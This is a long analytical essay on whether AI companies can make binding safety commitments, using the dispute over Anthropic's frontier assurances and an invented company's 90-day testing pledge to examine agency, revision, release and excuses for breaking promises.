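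Hawley's view rules out less than Velasquez's. She can accept that companies act, ask them to be reliable, and hold the people who run them responsible when they aren't. Schneier would have government enforce that reliability. Neither has to feel betrayed by a company to support inspecting it.

A sceptic who denies that companies can make promises loses one kind of complaint. Suppose an AI company dropped its safety commitments every time a competitor caught up. Once people noticed the pattern, the company would be quite predictable, and someone who cared only about prediction could plan around it and would have nothing further to hold against it. A researcher who had turned down another job because of what the company said would still have a grievance, but only if the company was able to make her a promise and had made one.

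## Is trusting the company the same as trusting its leaders and staff?

People often judge an AI company by the employees they know. An engineer considering a job at Anthropic may have met three of its researchers and found them candid and worried about the right things. How much this should raise her confidence in the company's promises depends on how much say those three researchers have in whether the company keeps them, and they may have very little.

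One of the commenters who held that a company can be trusted or distrusted also remarked that trust "isn't necessarily conserved" when a group combines its members' preferences or decisions. A company may be more or less reliable than its members, so we can't work out its honesty by adding up theirs. The discursive dilemma is one way this difference can arise, but an ordinary division of labour is enough to cause it.

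### Honest people, unreliable company

Suppose a company promises to tell outside testers about any serious flaw it finds in a model before release. The company keeps this promise only if an engineer notices the flaw, a manager passes on her report, a lawyer clears the disclosure, and an executive holds the release until the testers have answered. All four are conscientious, and each does their part 95% of the time. If their lapses are unrelated, all four do their parts about 81% of the time (0.95 to the fourth power). The company therefore breaks its promise almost one time in five, although each person fails only one time in twenty. If the promise depended on ten such people, the company would keep it only about 60% of the time.

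A company can also be more reliable than the people who run it. Suppose three executives must all agree before the company releases a model with a safeguard missing, and each would approve the release half the time. If they decide independently, all three will approve it only one time in eight. Someone who wouldn't trust any of them with the decision could still be fairly confident that the company would refuse. But executives who own the same shares and fear the same competitor are likely to approve the same releases, and then requiring three approvals instead of one adds little protection.

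A chief executive might likewise be willing to train models on customers' confidential documents, but be unable to because the contracts forbid it and the engineers would refuse. If the staff treat the contract as decisive, customers can trust the company in Bennett's sense, because they expect the company to be motivated by its commitment. If only the threat of a lawsuit holds the chief executive back, customers are relying on the courts instead.

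Outsiders are more likely to overlook a company's unreliability when its people are honest, because they mostly meet those people. An employee may sincerely tell a recruit that the company would never do a certain thing, but have no part in the decision when the time comes. The recruit therefore learns little from her about what the company will do.

### What happens to a promise when the leaders change?

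Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that new leaders take over who do not feel bound by the old leaders' promises. A promise that depends only on the people in charge then has an 80% chance of lasting one year, a 64% chance of lasting two, and about a 33% chance of lasting five. Over four years, the period OpenAI named in 2023 when it dedicated computing power to controlling future AI systems, the chance would be about 41%.

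A company can improve these odds by writing its promises into policy, telling incoming leaders about them, and employing staff who expect those leaders to keep them. If three out of four new leadership teams then accept the promises, the yearly risk of a promise being dropped falls from 20% to 5%, and it has a 77% chance of lasting five years.

These figures are only illustrative, and they treat every year alike. But investors and boards are more likely to replace leaders when a company is in trouble, which may also be when a safety promise has become expensive to keep. The calculation also leaves out leaders who stay and change their minds. Turnover doesn't explain the dispute over Anthropic's model releases, for example, because Dario Amodei was chief executive both when people came away from talks with him thinking that the company would hold back its best models and when it released a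 model it considered better than its competitors'.

### Who can promise on a company's behalf?

We need to know whether the company made a promise before we ask whether its new leaders must keep it. Courts face a similar question when a firm denies that it is bound by a contract one of its people signed. They answer it with the law of agency, which covers people (agents) who act for someone else (the principal).

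An agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, because of what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act as she does. A chief executive has it when the board tells him to sign an agreement. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that she may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal did, such as giving her the title of chief executive. The agent's own claim to have authority isn't enough, because otherwise any employee could bind a company just by making that claim.

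An executive can have one of these two kinds of authority without the other. Suppose a board privately forbids its chief executive to promise release dates, and he promises one to a customer who doesn't know of the ban. He had no actual authority, but the company may still be bound. A customer who knew of the ban would have no such claim. A job title also normally implies authority only over ordinary business, so an outsider who is promised something unusual, such as that the company will never sell its best product, may be expected to check that the board agrees.

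These rules help identify which statements were made on an AI company's behalf, though courts developed them for contracts and not every authorized remark is a promise. When a board adopts a safety policy, the people who publish it have actual authority. A chief executive who describes the company's strategy to a prospective investor will usually have at least apparent authority. A researcher chatting at a party usually has neither, though her remarks may be good evidence of what people at the company believe. They could count for more if the company knew its staff were giving such assurances and let outsiders keep believing them.

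### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. A company pushes it by releasing a model better than any competitor's. Many people who worry about AI dislike this because competitors then hurry to catch up. Several of Anthropic's early supporters believed it had promised not to push the frontier.

The published sentence they usually cite comes from a passage in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) about research that makes models more capable in general. The company wrote that it mostly didn't publish such research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It added that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly, and that it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best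 public models had narrowed.

In context, the sentence gives the reason for a policy on publishing research. The history of Claude suggests that Anthropic was cautious about releases, but it isn't a promise about later ones. In the same essay, Anthropic said it soon planned to make "externally legible commitments" on safety standards and outside evaluation, but it didn't include staying behind competitors. On its own, the essay would be weak evidence of a promise.

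People heard more definite commitments in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood that the company would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but give outsiders access only to second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to move first. He thought Claude 1 and Claude 2 fit that policy. Samin later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which had also invested early in Anthropic, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz.

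Employees told outsiders similar things. One said that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the race so that its research would be relevant, but not in the lead, to avoid speeding the race up. A critic who had publicly cited Amodei's conversations said that more typical evidence came from employees who had agreed that Anthropic's position implied holding back. The critic didn't want to name those employees.

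When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, some people thought it was so close to the best existing models that it hadn't "meaningfully" advanced the frontier. In a discussion of Anthropic's next model, someone reported asking the company whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The company said that it didn't, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out.

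One commenter defended Anthropic by distinguishing current intentions, commitments that extreme events might override, and solemn vows. The commenter argued that critics had mistaken "one offhand line in a blog post" for a vow, and that the word "wish" was weak because people say they wish they didn't have to do things they fully intend to do. The commenter suggested reading most statements about the future as if the speaker had first admitted to not really believing in plans and to making things up along the way.

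But the commenter recognised that, under this defence, people who had recommended working for Anthropic or funding it would have had to say that the company "sort of" felt, for now, that it would be good not to push the frontier. The commenter thought people would have behaved differently if those had been the only arguments in the company's favour. Anthropic may therefore have gained staff, money and goodwill from a stronger reading of its words than it now accepts.

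This was the critics' main reply. One found it strange that so many people had picked up the same misunderstanding from several sources over several years, and that it happened to benefit Anthropic. Another thought a responsible company would have cleared the matter up once it heard what people believed, either by apologising for the confusion and explaining how it would avoid more, or by saying that it had meant to hold back and describing what had changed. One critic would have been much less unhappy if Anthropic had announced that nothing said by its employees, including its chief executive, binds the company unless it is in writing on its website. That announcement would have clarified employees' authority to bind the company and warned people about later assurances, but it couldn't have undone their reliance on earlier ones.

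The defender answered that it was hard to blame Anthropic for staying quiet when critics were so hostile to everything it said. The defender added that almost nobody outside a small community wanted an explanation, and that customers mostly wanted better models. These points might excuse Anthropic from making a public announcement, but they don't explain why it couldn't have written to Moskovitz. The defender also conceded that the matter would be more serious if an investor or employee had made substantial commitments because of the impression and later felt betrayed. According to Samin, some people who received these assurances now think Amodei went back on his word.

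At least one listener, Gwern, had relied on the impression in a small way. When someone asked whether he would keep sharing ideas with Anthropic, he said the company hardly needed them, but that he would probably stop for a while. He also concluded that he should have read its Responsible Scaling Policy more carefully.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith saw at least some evidence that early investors came away with the impression that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier. If it had made that commitment and broken it, he thought, that would be a reason to doubt it would keep others. But the company had made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggested to him that its reluctance was real, though it could be outweighed. He thought that benefiting from a real reluctance that later gives way was different from breaking a promise. Carlsmith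 was about to start work at Anthropic when he wrote this, but the distinction is fair.

Amodei's exact words are missing from the evidence. Moskovitz and Gwern reported their impressions, and an honest listener can easily remember "we intend to" as "we will". If Amodei said "we will" to someone deciding whether to invest, he probably had apparent authority to say it, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't be a promise by the company. If he said "we intend to", Anthropic broke no promise by changing its plans. Even then, a company that knows an investor is relying on a plan it described to him should tell him when it drops the plan, since the plan may be why he invested. On the available evidence, a broken promise is unproven, but the complaint that Anthropic failed to correct a misunderstanding that benefited it is strong.

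One critic listed other possibilities, including that Amodei had chosen words to reassure without committing himself, and that he had misled himself. The critic argued, largely correctly, that outsiders can decide how to treat his next reassurance without knowing which explanation is true. If intelligent listeners have left friendly conversations with an expectation that the company doesn't recognise, the next listener should ask for the commitment in writing.

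### Can the staff hold the leaders to their word?

Many outsiders are reassured by the staff because they think conscientious people would notice if their leaders were deceiving everyone, and would leave. The Anthropic employee who had written down the red lines that would make him resign was offering some reassurance of this kind, and at least one reader wondered how much to infer from his staying.

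Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the leaders have lied about something serious. If they have, there is a 40% chance that a particular employee will find out and resign over it. If they haven't, he will stay. When the outsider learns that he has stayed, the estimate should fall from 50% to 37.5%. His staying is therefore weak evidence that the leaders haven't lied, and it would be weaker if he were unlikely to find out or if his red lines allowed some lying. The reader who questioned him accepted that his red lines might allow some, having worked for several chief executives who occasionally lied. Outsiders can learn more from an employee's red lines when he publishes them in advance, and Samin asked Anthropic's staff to do something similar by recording what evidence would make them leave.

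Someone who works at Anthropic offered another reason for confidence. They argued that its leaders would find it very hard to keep up a coordinated deception about their aims, because the company is full of the kind of people who left OpenAI in protest. This is a good argument against a conspiracy, but the same person thought it much more plausible that Anthropic would harm its mission without one. Their list of ways this might happen included weak oversight, dropped tasks, self-serving reporting, well-meaning leaders with mistaken or biased beliefs about what would help, and decision-makers who never stop to think about the consequences.

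If that account is right, the staff are a weaker check than they seem. Few people resign because a colleague forgot to follow something up, or because the leaders' latest explanation was a little more flattering than the facts. The insider suggested that employees ask which people they could trust to run a given project competently, which biases persisted in their part of the company, and which dropped tasks they could pick up themselves. These are sensible questions for an employee, but an outsider usually can't answer any of them.

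Employees can also report a problem without leaving. On its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists three main channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the RSP. It also describes confidentiality protections meant to let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The anonymous channel should make it easier for a junior employee to report that a required test never took place. It is less suited to the frontier dispute, in which nobody accused the company of violating the RSP, and a promisee outside the company doesn't learn of a problem through an internal report.

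Owning shares in the company gives staff another reason to hesitate. An employee whose savings are mostly in Anthropic shares loses money if she forces the company into an expensive pause. Employees who plan to give their wealth away can also have reason to want the share price to stay high. Anthropic offered to match early employees' donated shares three to one, on up to half of their holdings. An employee with 100 shares who pledged 50 would bring in another 150 from the company, so charity would receive 200. If the share price fell by half, so would the value of her gift. The match is now one to one for new staff, while early employees keep the old terms. None of this shows that anybody has stayed silent for money.

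The commenter who thought Anthropic's staff took their leaders too much at their word also explained why they might. Most employees who care about safety are busy with their jobs, and becoming confident enough about something like a state bill to challenge the leaders usefully would take a lot of work. The commenter suggested that staff could leave such judgements to somebody with less of a conflict of interest, who could do the work once for everyone. Another participant replied that people who give their working lives to a company have a duty to find out whether it is doing harm, and that staff already have much of the context they need.

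Pressure from staff wouldn't always improve what a company does. The same commenter believed that it had probably been good for Anthropic to push the frontier and that staff resistance would have made things worse, but also thought its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. Someone can therefore welcome the result of a decision and still object to how the leaders described their plans beforehand, a problem that staff will tend to miss if they judge their leaders only by results.

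### Joining and leaving

Carlsmith led a team studying the impact of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. He thought this might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well, though he wasn't confident. The work suited his background, and he wanted direct experience of the kind of company he had been writing about. He thought Anthropic was good for the world on balance, but said he might have joined even if he had thought otherwise, so long as his own work there did good.

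He published his reasons partly because he worried that people would read his move as a stronger endorsement than it was and trust the company too much. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future at 10 percent or more, and thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. He expected that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial pressure. He was also wary of any case for the company that relied on it doing the right thing even if that crippled its business.

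Carlsmith was therefore willing to work with these people on this project, but not to count on the company to keep the kind of commitment that matters most. He also tried to protect himself from the pressures of the job. He agreed with Anthropic in advance that he would need approval only for public writing about his work there, and could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke for himself. If he couldn't write what he wanted to, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably quit or see his shares lose their value. Because he published these conditions, other people can later ask him about them, which they can't do with an employee who keeps their red lines private.

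Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and made his letter to colleagues public. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society, and that he wanted to do other work, including writing. Sharma was well placed to see pressure inside the company, so his remark about it is a serious one, and it fits the insider's picture of well-meaning people drifting from their values. But he didn't name a bad decision or a commitment that Anthropic had broken, so readers can't tell from the letter whether to rely on a particular safeguard.

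## What would count as breaking a commitment?

A complaint that a company broke a specific commitment should be easier to judge than Mrinank Sharma's general remarks about Anthropic. But two people can agree on what a company published and what it later did, and still disagree about whether it broke the commitment.

In an invented example, an AI company called Larkfield publishes this pledge on its website in January: "We will give independent testers at least 90 days with every new model before we release it." In September it releases a model that the testers have had for only 30 days. Whether Larkfield has broken a commitment depends on the answers to seven questions.

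1. Did someone entitled to speak for the company make a promise, and invite others to rely on it?
2. What conditions did the promise carry, and how did its terms allow the company to amend it?
3. Has the company acted against the promise, or only said that it will?
4. Did the promisees release the company, or did a stated condition lapse?
5. Did the company explain itself, before it acted, to the people who had relied on the promise?
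6. Does the explanation cite new facts, or facts that the company could have foreseen when it promised?
7. Did the company acknowledge the cost to others, or make it good?

The answers lead to one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | How Larkfield could earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it promised, as the promisees would reasonably have understood it. | Testers get the finished model on 1 June, and Larkfield releases it on 1 September. |
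| Lapsed | The obligation ended before the company acted, through release or a stated condition. | The pledge ran "until the law requires outside testing", and such a law took effect in August. |
| Revised | The company changed the promise as its terms allowed, before acting against the old version. | The pledge allowed changes on 30 days' notice, and Larkfield gave notice in July. |
| Excused | The promise still held, but the company had a good enough reason to depart from it and dealt properly with those who had relied on it. | Criminals are using a flaw in the old model to attack hospitals. Larkfield warns the testers, releases the repaired model early and pays for the testing to continue. |
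| Broken | The promise still held, and the company failed to keep it without such a reason. | A competitor releases a better model, and Larkfield doesn't want to wait. |
| Never sincere | The company didn't intend to keep the promise when it made it. | Before the pledge appeared, managers had already decided to allow only 30 days. |

The last verdict can apply alongside any of the others. A company might publish a pledge it intends to ignore, then keep it because journalists start asking about it. None of these verdicts applies to a statement that was never a promise, though it may still have been dishonest or careless.

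### Did the company promise anything?

Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, describes a woman who has hired a coach to take people to a demonstration on Saturday and asks a friend whether to keep him a seat. If he predicts that he will come, he must be sincere, have decent grounds for the prediction, and warn her if he finds that he won't be there. If he says that he has decided to come, he owes her much the same. In both cases, a phone call on Saturday morning is enough if he isn't coming, but if he promises to come, he must turn up.

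If Larkfield had written "We expect to give testers about 90 days", it would have owed them a prompt warning when its plans changed. Instead it wrote "We will give", which could express either an intention or a promise. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two, partly because they disagree about why promises are binding. Many explain the obligation to keep a promise as a duty to follow the rules of a useful or fair social practice. Others, such as Scanlon (1998) in *Promising*, think that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

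T. M. Scanlon's theory belongs to the second group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out its central principle, Principle F. Suppose A knows that B wants to be sure A will do something. To reassure B, A deliberately leads B to expect it, and has good reason to think this has worked. If each of them knows all this about the other, A must do it unless B agrees that A need not or A has some special justification. Larkfield's pledge fits the principle well, because the company knew that testers, customers and legislators wanted an assurance about testing and published the pledge to give them one.

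David Owens thinks Scanlon leaves out a condition on promising, which is that the speaker must communicate an intention to take on an obligation. In a case he takes from the legal scholar Charles Fried, someone sells a house, keeps the empty plot next door, and tells the buyer that he intends to build himself a home there. Several years later he sells the plot to someone who builds a petrol station on it. Scanlon holds that people who don't want to bind themselves in such cases should say at the time that they may change their minds. Owens finds it rather unfair to hold the seller to his plan just because he forgot to add that warning, but he admits the buyer might say that the seller's words, in that setting, did express an intention to bind himself.

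A company has less excuse than the seller for forgetting the warning. Its staff draft a pledge, its lawyers read it and its executives approve it, and any of them could add "this is our present plan, and we are not promising it". The plan can still be just as credible with that sentence. Owens points out that a person can firmly announce a decision, encourage others to plan around it, and still decline to promise. If Larkfield leaves the sentence out because it would put off recruits, it has chosen to let them read the pledge as a promise.

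A company can make a commitment without using the word "promise". Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* (2010) discusses politicians before an election and calls a pledge a kind of promise. It cites the philosopher J. L. Austin, who held that a speaker can promise by implying the words in the right circumstances.

A company might also appear to commit itself by honest mistake. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah held that a promise is valid whenever people can reasonably take someone's behaviour to show an intention to bind himself, whatever he really intended. Owens replies with the case of a man who thinks he is rehearsing his wedding, with an old flame standing in for the bride, when he is in fact marrying the old flame. It would be absurd to hold him morally to the marriage. But the man cannot discover his mistake before the ceremony ends, while a company that publishes a pledge can read what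 people say about it the next day. Atiyah's standard is therefore fairer for published commitments, with an exception for a company that corrects a misreading as soon as it learns of it.

Scanlon and Owens also differ about companies that nobody believes. Scanlon considers a spendthrift friend who has broken so many promises to repay loans that the lender expects nothing from his latest one. If a promise binds only because of the expectation it creates, the friend seems to owe nothing, which is hard to accept. By the same reasoning, Larkfield could avoid being bound by future promises if it became notorious for breaking earlier ones. The test is therefore whether the company invited people to rely on it, not how many were confident that it would deliver.

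Owens can explain the friend's debt more easily. He argues that people want promises partly for the authority they give. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to decide whether you must drive me. I can insist on the lift even if you discover that I am in poor shape and the walk would do me good, or I can let you off. Joseph Raz had earlier described promising as a "normative power", an ability to create or remove duties by an act intended to do so, and he said that institutions have such powers too. Murphy (2025), who defends a rival view derived from David Hume's, says that Raz's account is now perhaps the most common among philosophers.

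On this view, Larkfield gave up some of its freedom to decide how long testing should last. Its executives may conclude in September that 30 days is enough, and they may be right. That doesn't release them from the commitment, just as a driver who promised someone a ride isn't released by thinking the walk would do them good.

### Can a company promise something and keep the right to change it?

Suppose Larkfield had added the sentence "We may change this policy at any time." Critics of such clauses say that a company that can change its commitment at will has committed itself to nothing. Contract lawyers call the extreme case an illusory promise, one whose words leave performance entirely up to the person making it. An example is a factory owner telling a merchant, "I will buy as much coal from you as I feel like buying." The owner could buy none and still have done everything he said, so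 a court would not count his statement as a promise.

Thomas Hobbes made the same point about people who make promises to themselves. He wrote that "he that can bind, can release," so someone who is bound only to himself is not bound. If Larkfield can release itself from its pledge to the testers, the pledge seems no more binding than a private resolution, even though Larkfield published it.

Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, defends the opposite view. He argues that people often take on real obligations to each other while keeping the power to end them. He calls these obligations "commitments", a narrower use of the word than the companies' own. In his main example, Paula and John agree to be faithful to each other, and either can end the arrangement by telling the other. Until one of them does, John can demand that Paula keep to it and blame her if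 she doesn't. If Paula had made him a promise instead, only John could release her from it.

Molina anticipates the objection that an obligation you can cancel isn't an obligation. Hobbes thought that obligation begins where liberty ends, and Bernard Williams described moral obligation as inescapable. Molina answers that we can't settle the question by definition and should ask what purposes obligations serve. He thinks people sometimes need to hand over control when they bind themselves to others, but also need to be able to bind themselves without doing so.

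His example supports him insofar as the order of events matters. Paula cheats on John if she sees someone else on Monday and tells him on Tuesday that their arrangement is over, but not if she tells him first. In the same way, Larkfield would act within its terms if it announced a shorter testing period on 1 September and released its model the next day. It would break even this weaker promise if it released the model before changing the website, or if it edited the page without announcing the change, because Molina's kind of obligation ends only when the other party hears that it has ended.

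Paula may still owe John something after she ends the arrangement properly. If she ends it without a good reason and does him serious harm, Molina thinks John can resent it and demand an explanation, although he can no longer demand that she be faithful. Testers who turned down other work to be free to test Larkfield's model could make the same complaint about a change that the small print allowed.

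Molina's comparison is less helpful for deciding whether a company should be able to cancel a safety pledge on its own. As he says, fidelity is valuable partly because both partners are willing to continue it. But outside testing is most valuable when the company would rather skip it. A pledge that the company can cancel as soon as it feels tempted gives people little protection against that temptation.

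A notice period gives outsiders more to rely on. Courts will often enforce a contract that one side can end only after giving notice, because that side is bound during the notice period. Suppose Larkfield must give 30 days' notice of any change to its 90-day testing pledge, and testers receive a new model on 1 March. Under the pledge, Larkfield can't release the model before 30 May. But if it gives notice on 1 March that it is dropping the pledge, it can release the model on 31 March. Outsiders can therefore count on only 30 days of testing, and the other 60 depend on Larkfield choosing to keep the pledge. Larkfield could fix this by adding that changes apply only to models whose testing hasn't begun. Testers would then get the full 90 days with any model they had already received, and the company could still change its policy for the next one.

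Companies have good reasons to want that freedom, and critics should also want bad rules to be easy to replace. Larkfield might learn that new methods let testers do three months' work in two weeks, or that testers find most serious flaws only when they have six months. A company stuck with an outdated rule may spend its safety staff's time on satisfying the wording. If the public treats every revision as a betrayal, other companies will publish less.

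The company itself decides which rules are bad, usually when they have become expensive. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a revision that improves testing from one that saves money. Readers also remember a figure like "90 days" better than an amendment clause further down the page, and the company benefits from that.

A promise to follow a policy until the company announces a change is a real promise, but a weaker one than most readers will assume. It forbids secret departures and late announcements, and a notice period adds some protection for people who have made plans. The company deserves credit for that much. It shouldn't get credit for more by telling recruits that it has bound itself to the policy, then citing the clause that allows changes when it wants to make one. If its representatives gave people the impression of a stronger promise, the company should be judged by that promise.

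### Has the company acted against it?

Larkfield might give testers an unfinished version of the model on 1 June, keep training it all summer, and release a much more capable version on 1 September. It might give them the finished model but limit them to 20 questions a day. Or it might sell the model to 5,000 customers in July and call this a "preview", so that the official release comes after 90 days. In each case Larkfield could argue that it had kept the pledge as written.

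On Scanlon's theory, whether the company broke its promise depends on what it led people to expect. Anyone reading the pledge would have expected the testers to have a fair chance to find problems in the model before the public could use it. None of the three schemes provides that, so Larkfield has broken its promise in each. Owens reaches the same result by asking what Larkfield gave the promisees. It gave them a say over whether the public would get a model that outsiders hadn't properly tested, and it can't take that back by renaming the release.

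The purpose of a pledge has to be one that both sides could see when it was made. Otherwise, any disappointed reader could add to it. An activist may have hoped that Larkfield would cancel a model if the testers disliked it, but the pledge didn't say so. Larkfield could give testers 90 days, read their report and disagree with it without breaking the pledge, though that might be reckless.

Occasionally a company breaks the letter of a pledge but respects its purpose. Suppose it has promised testers 90 days before a release, but they finish on the 85th day, report that they need no more time, and agree to a release on the 86th. Nobody would sensibly call this a broken promise, because the 90 days were meant to give the testers enough time, and they had it.

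Vague wording makes breach harder to establish. If Larkfield had promised "adequate time for outside testing", an outsider couldn't show from the length alone that 30 days was too short. But the company would still have to judge honestly what was adequate. Similarly, when a contract requires a buyer to pay only if he is satisfied with the goods, courts generally require him to judge them honestly, which stops the contract from being illusory. Larkfield would break even the vague promise if it released after 30 days without answering a report from its own safety team that testers needed at least 60, or if nobody at the company ever asked how long would be adequate.

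A company may also announce a departure from a pledge before it happens, as when Larkfield says in June that testers will have only 30 days with September's model. If the pledge's terms allow the change and the company gives the required notice, it has revised the pledge. If the pledge had no amendment clause, the case is harder, because no untested model has yet reached the public.

English judges faced a similar problem in *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853). In April 1852 De la Tour hired Hochster as a courier for a three-month tour of Europe, starting on 1 June. On 11 May he wrote to say he had changed his mind, and Hochster sued later that month. De la Tour's lawyers argued that he couldn't have broken the agreement before 1 June, when the work was due to start. The court found for Hochster, reasoning that someone in his position should be free to look for other work straight away rather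 than stay idle and ready for a tour that wasn't going to happen.

Lawyers call a clear refusal to perform, made before performance is due, an anticipatory breach. The injured party can treat it as a breach at once, or wait and hold the other side to the agreement. The other side can usually withdraw the refusal until the injured party has acted on it. A remark that performance might be difficult doesn't count as a refusal.

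Larkfield isn't legally liable, since it has signed no contract with the public, but the comparison with contract law is useful. A testing firm that has kept three people free for the summer needs to know in June whether to find them other work. If it reassigns them because of Larkfield's announcement, it can fairly say that Larkfield has already broken its promise. If Larkfield withdraws the announcement after a week, before anyone has changed their plans, it hasn't broken the promise, although the testers may want a contract next time.

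A breach announced early does less damage than a surprise one, because people have time to protect themselves and to argue against it. If critics condemn a company just as harshly for announcing a breach as for committing one in secret, it will have less reason to announce anything. An announcement that the pledge didn't allow for can't count as a proper revision, but it should still count in the company's favour when people judge how serious the breach was.

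### Who could release a company from a public pledge?

If Larkfield had made its promise to a single testing firm, it could have asked the firm in August to release it. The firm might have agreed out of sympathy, or in exchange for more time with the next model. If it had, Scanlon, Raz and Owens would all accept that the promise no longer bound Larkfield. They disagree about why promises bind, but on each of their theories the promisee can normally lift the obligation.

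A company can't release itself from a promise by giving a persuasive explanation. Suppose that on 1 September Larkfield publishes a frank and well-argued account of why 30 days of testing is enough. That account could satisfy the reader who asked in November 2025 whether Anthropic explains itself when it departs from a promise. But it gives the testers reasons to release Larkfield without showing that they have done so. A company can use an explanation to report that an obligation has ended because a condition lapsed or the promisees agreed.

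This is awkward for public pledges, because it is unclear whose agreement the company would need. If Larkfield made its promise to everyone, it would need the consent of millions of people, and some would certainly refuse, so it could never be released. If it had made the same promise privately, one phone call would have been enough.

Members of the public also want different things. The Conversation's *Making big manifesto promises is unethical and can be disastrous for politicians* observes that a pledge to tax mansions is a promise to some voters and a threat to mansion owners. Software developers waiting for Larkfield's model may see 90 days of testing as a nuisance and be happy to waive it. But their consent can't release Larkfield from what it owes the people who wanted the testing, just as mansion owners couldn't release a government from its pledge to tax them.

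A public pledge might instead have no promisee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kyle Fruh thinks that oaths create obligations that we don't owe to any particular person. A doctor's oath might be an example. If Larkfield's pledge were such an oath, nobody could release the company from it, and nobody could complain that breaking it wronged them in particular. That doesn't fit the case of the testing firm that turned down other work, because the firm has a complaint that a passer-by who never heard of Larkfield doesn't share.

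It seems better to define the promisees as the people whom the company invited to rely on its pledge and who accepted. According to Owens, a promise needs acceptance, but people usually take silence as consent because a promise normally benefits its recipient. The promisees needn't all exist when the company makes the pledge. Hallie Liberto describes cases in which a promise seems to bind before its recipient has heard of it, or before anyone has settled who the recipient will be. A testing firm founded in March could therefore be a promisee of a pledge published in January. So could an engineer who joined Larkfield, or a hospital that chose Larkfield's model, because of the pledge.

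Each of these people could release Larkfield from what it owes them, but not from what it owes the others. The testers can accept losing 60 days of work, but they can't accept, on the hospital's behalf, the use of a model that outsiders have barely tested. A company might manage to consult 12 testing firms, but it won't be able to consult every customer.

Companies could deal with this when they write the pledge. Larkfield could name an outside body with the power to grant exceptions and publish its reasons, so that people who relied on the pledge would know from the start who could waive it. The body would have to be independent, because if Larkfield chose its members, paid them and could dismiss them, Larkfield would in effect be releasing itself from the pledge.

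Few public pledges name anyone of this kind, so a company that wants to stop following a pledge will usually have to show that a stated condition has lapsed, that the pledge's terms allowed the change, or that the company has a good enough excuse.

### When is a reason good enough?

Promises would be of little use if any reason for breaking them counted as an excuse. Raz argued that a promise gives the person who makes it a reason to do what they promised and a reason to disregard most considerations against doing it. Owens makes a similar point in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*. If something more entertaining comes up, conscientious people leave its appeal out of their deliberations rather than weighing it against the need to keep their promise.

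The profit Larkfield could make by releasing its model in July is not a good reason to break its promise. It promised 90 days of testing knowing that a shorter period would be more profitable, so the promise was worthless unless it ruled that reason out. The attacks on hospitals are a different kind of reason, because people are in danger, the new model would protect them, and many of those who wanted the testing wanted it to prevent this kind of harm. Scanlon's principle makes an exception for special justification, which could cover such cases.

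The Conversation takes a more generous view of changes of mind. It argues that someone who has promised to marry but comes to see the marriage as a dreadful mistake may have a duty to call off the wedding, and that politicians deserve praise for a U-turn unless they have clearly made it out of cynical expediency. This is right about promises that it would be wrong to carry out. But a decent person who calls off a wedding tells the other party before the day, and apologises even if the decision is right. The comparison also doesn't excuse a company that could easily keep its promise but finds that doing so costs more than it would like.

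Whether a fact is new matters because the company chose what to promise and when. Larkfield knew in January that its competitors released several models a year, so pledging to spend 90 days on testing meant waiting while they did so. If it says in September that a competitor has moved ahead, it is citing a risk it had accepted. It could have written an escape clause for that risk, and readers would then have known that the pledge might not hold if a competitor moved ahead. It would be different if the police found in August that spies had broken into the testers' computers. Larkfield could hardly have planned for that in January, and sending the testers another model might expose it to theft.

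Many facts are partly new and partly foreseeable. Larkfield may have known that testing was expensive without guessing that the price would triple. Since it set the terms, it should normally bear that risk, like a builder who quotes a fixed price. Its excuse is stronger if it can show that it asked for estimates before it made the pledge.

The timing of the explanation also matters. If Larkfield explains itself two weeks before the release, the hospital can put off installing the model and the testers can point out a mistake in its reasoning. If it waits until two weeks after the release, they only learn what has already happened to them. In a real emergency, Larkfield may have no time to consult anyone, but it can usually message its testers and customers that day. It should contact them directly, since few people check an old web page for changes.

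Breaking a commitment can cost other people money. Suppose the testing firm hired extra staff for 90 days at £1,000 a day, and Larkfield's early release made the last 60 days useless. If the firm can't cancel their contracts, it has lost £60,000. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that a promise is an invitation to rely on the person who makes it, and that breaking it wrongs only people who lose something by relying on it. Scanlon thinks that a disappointed expectation is enough. So a customer who chose Larkfield because of the pledge, but came to no harm, would have a complaint according to Scanlon but not Thomson.

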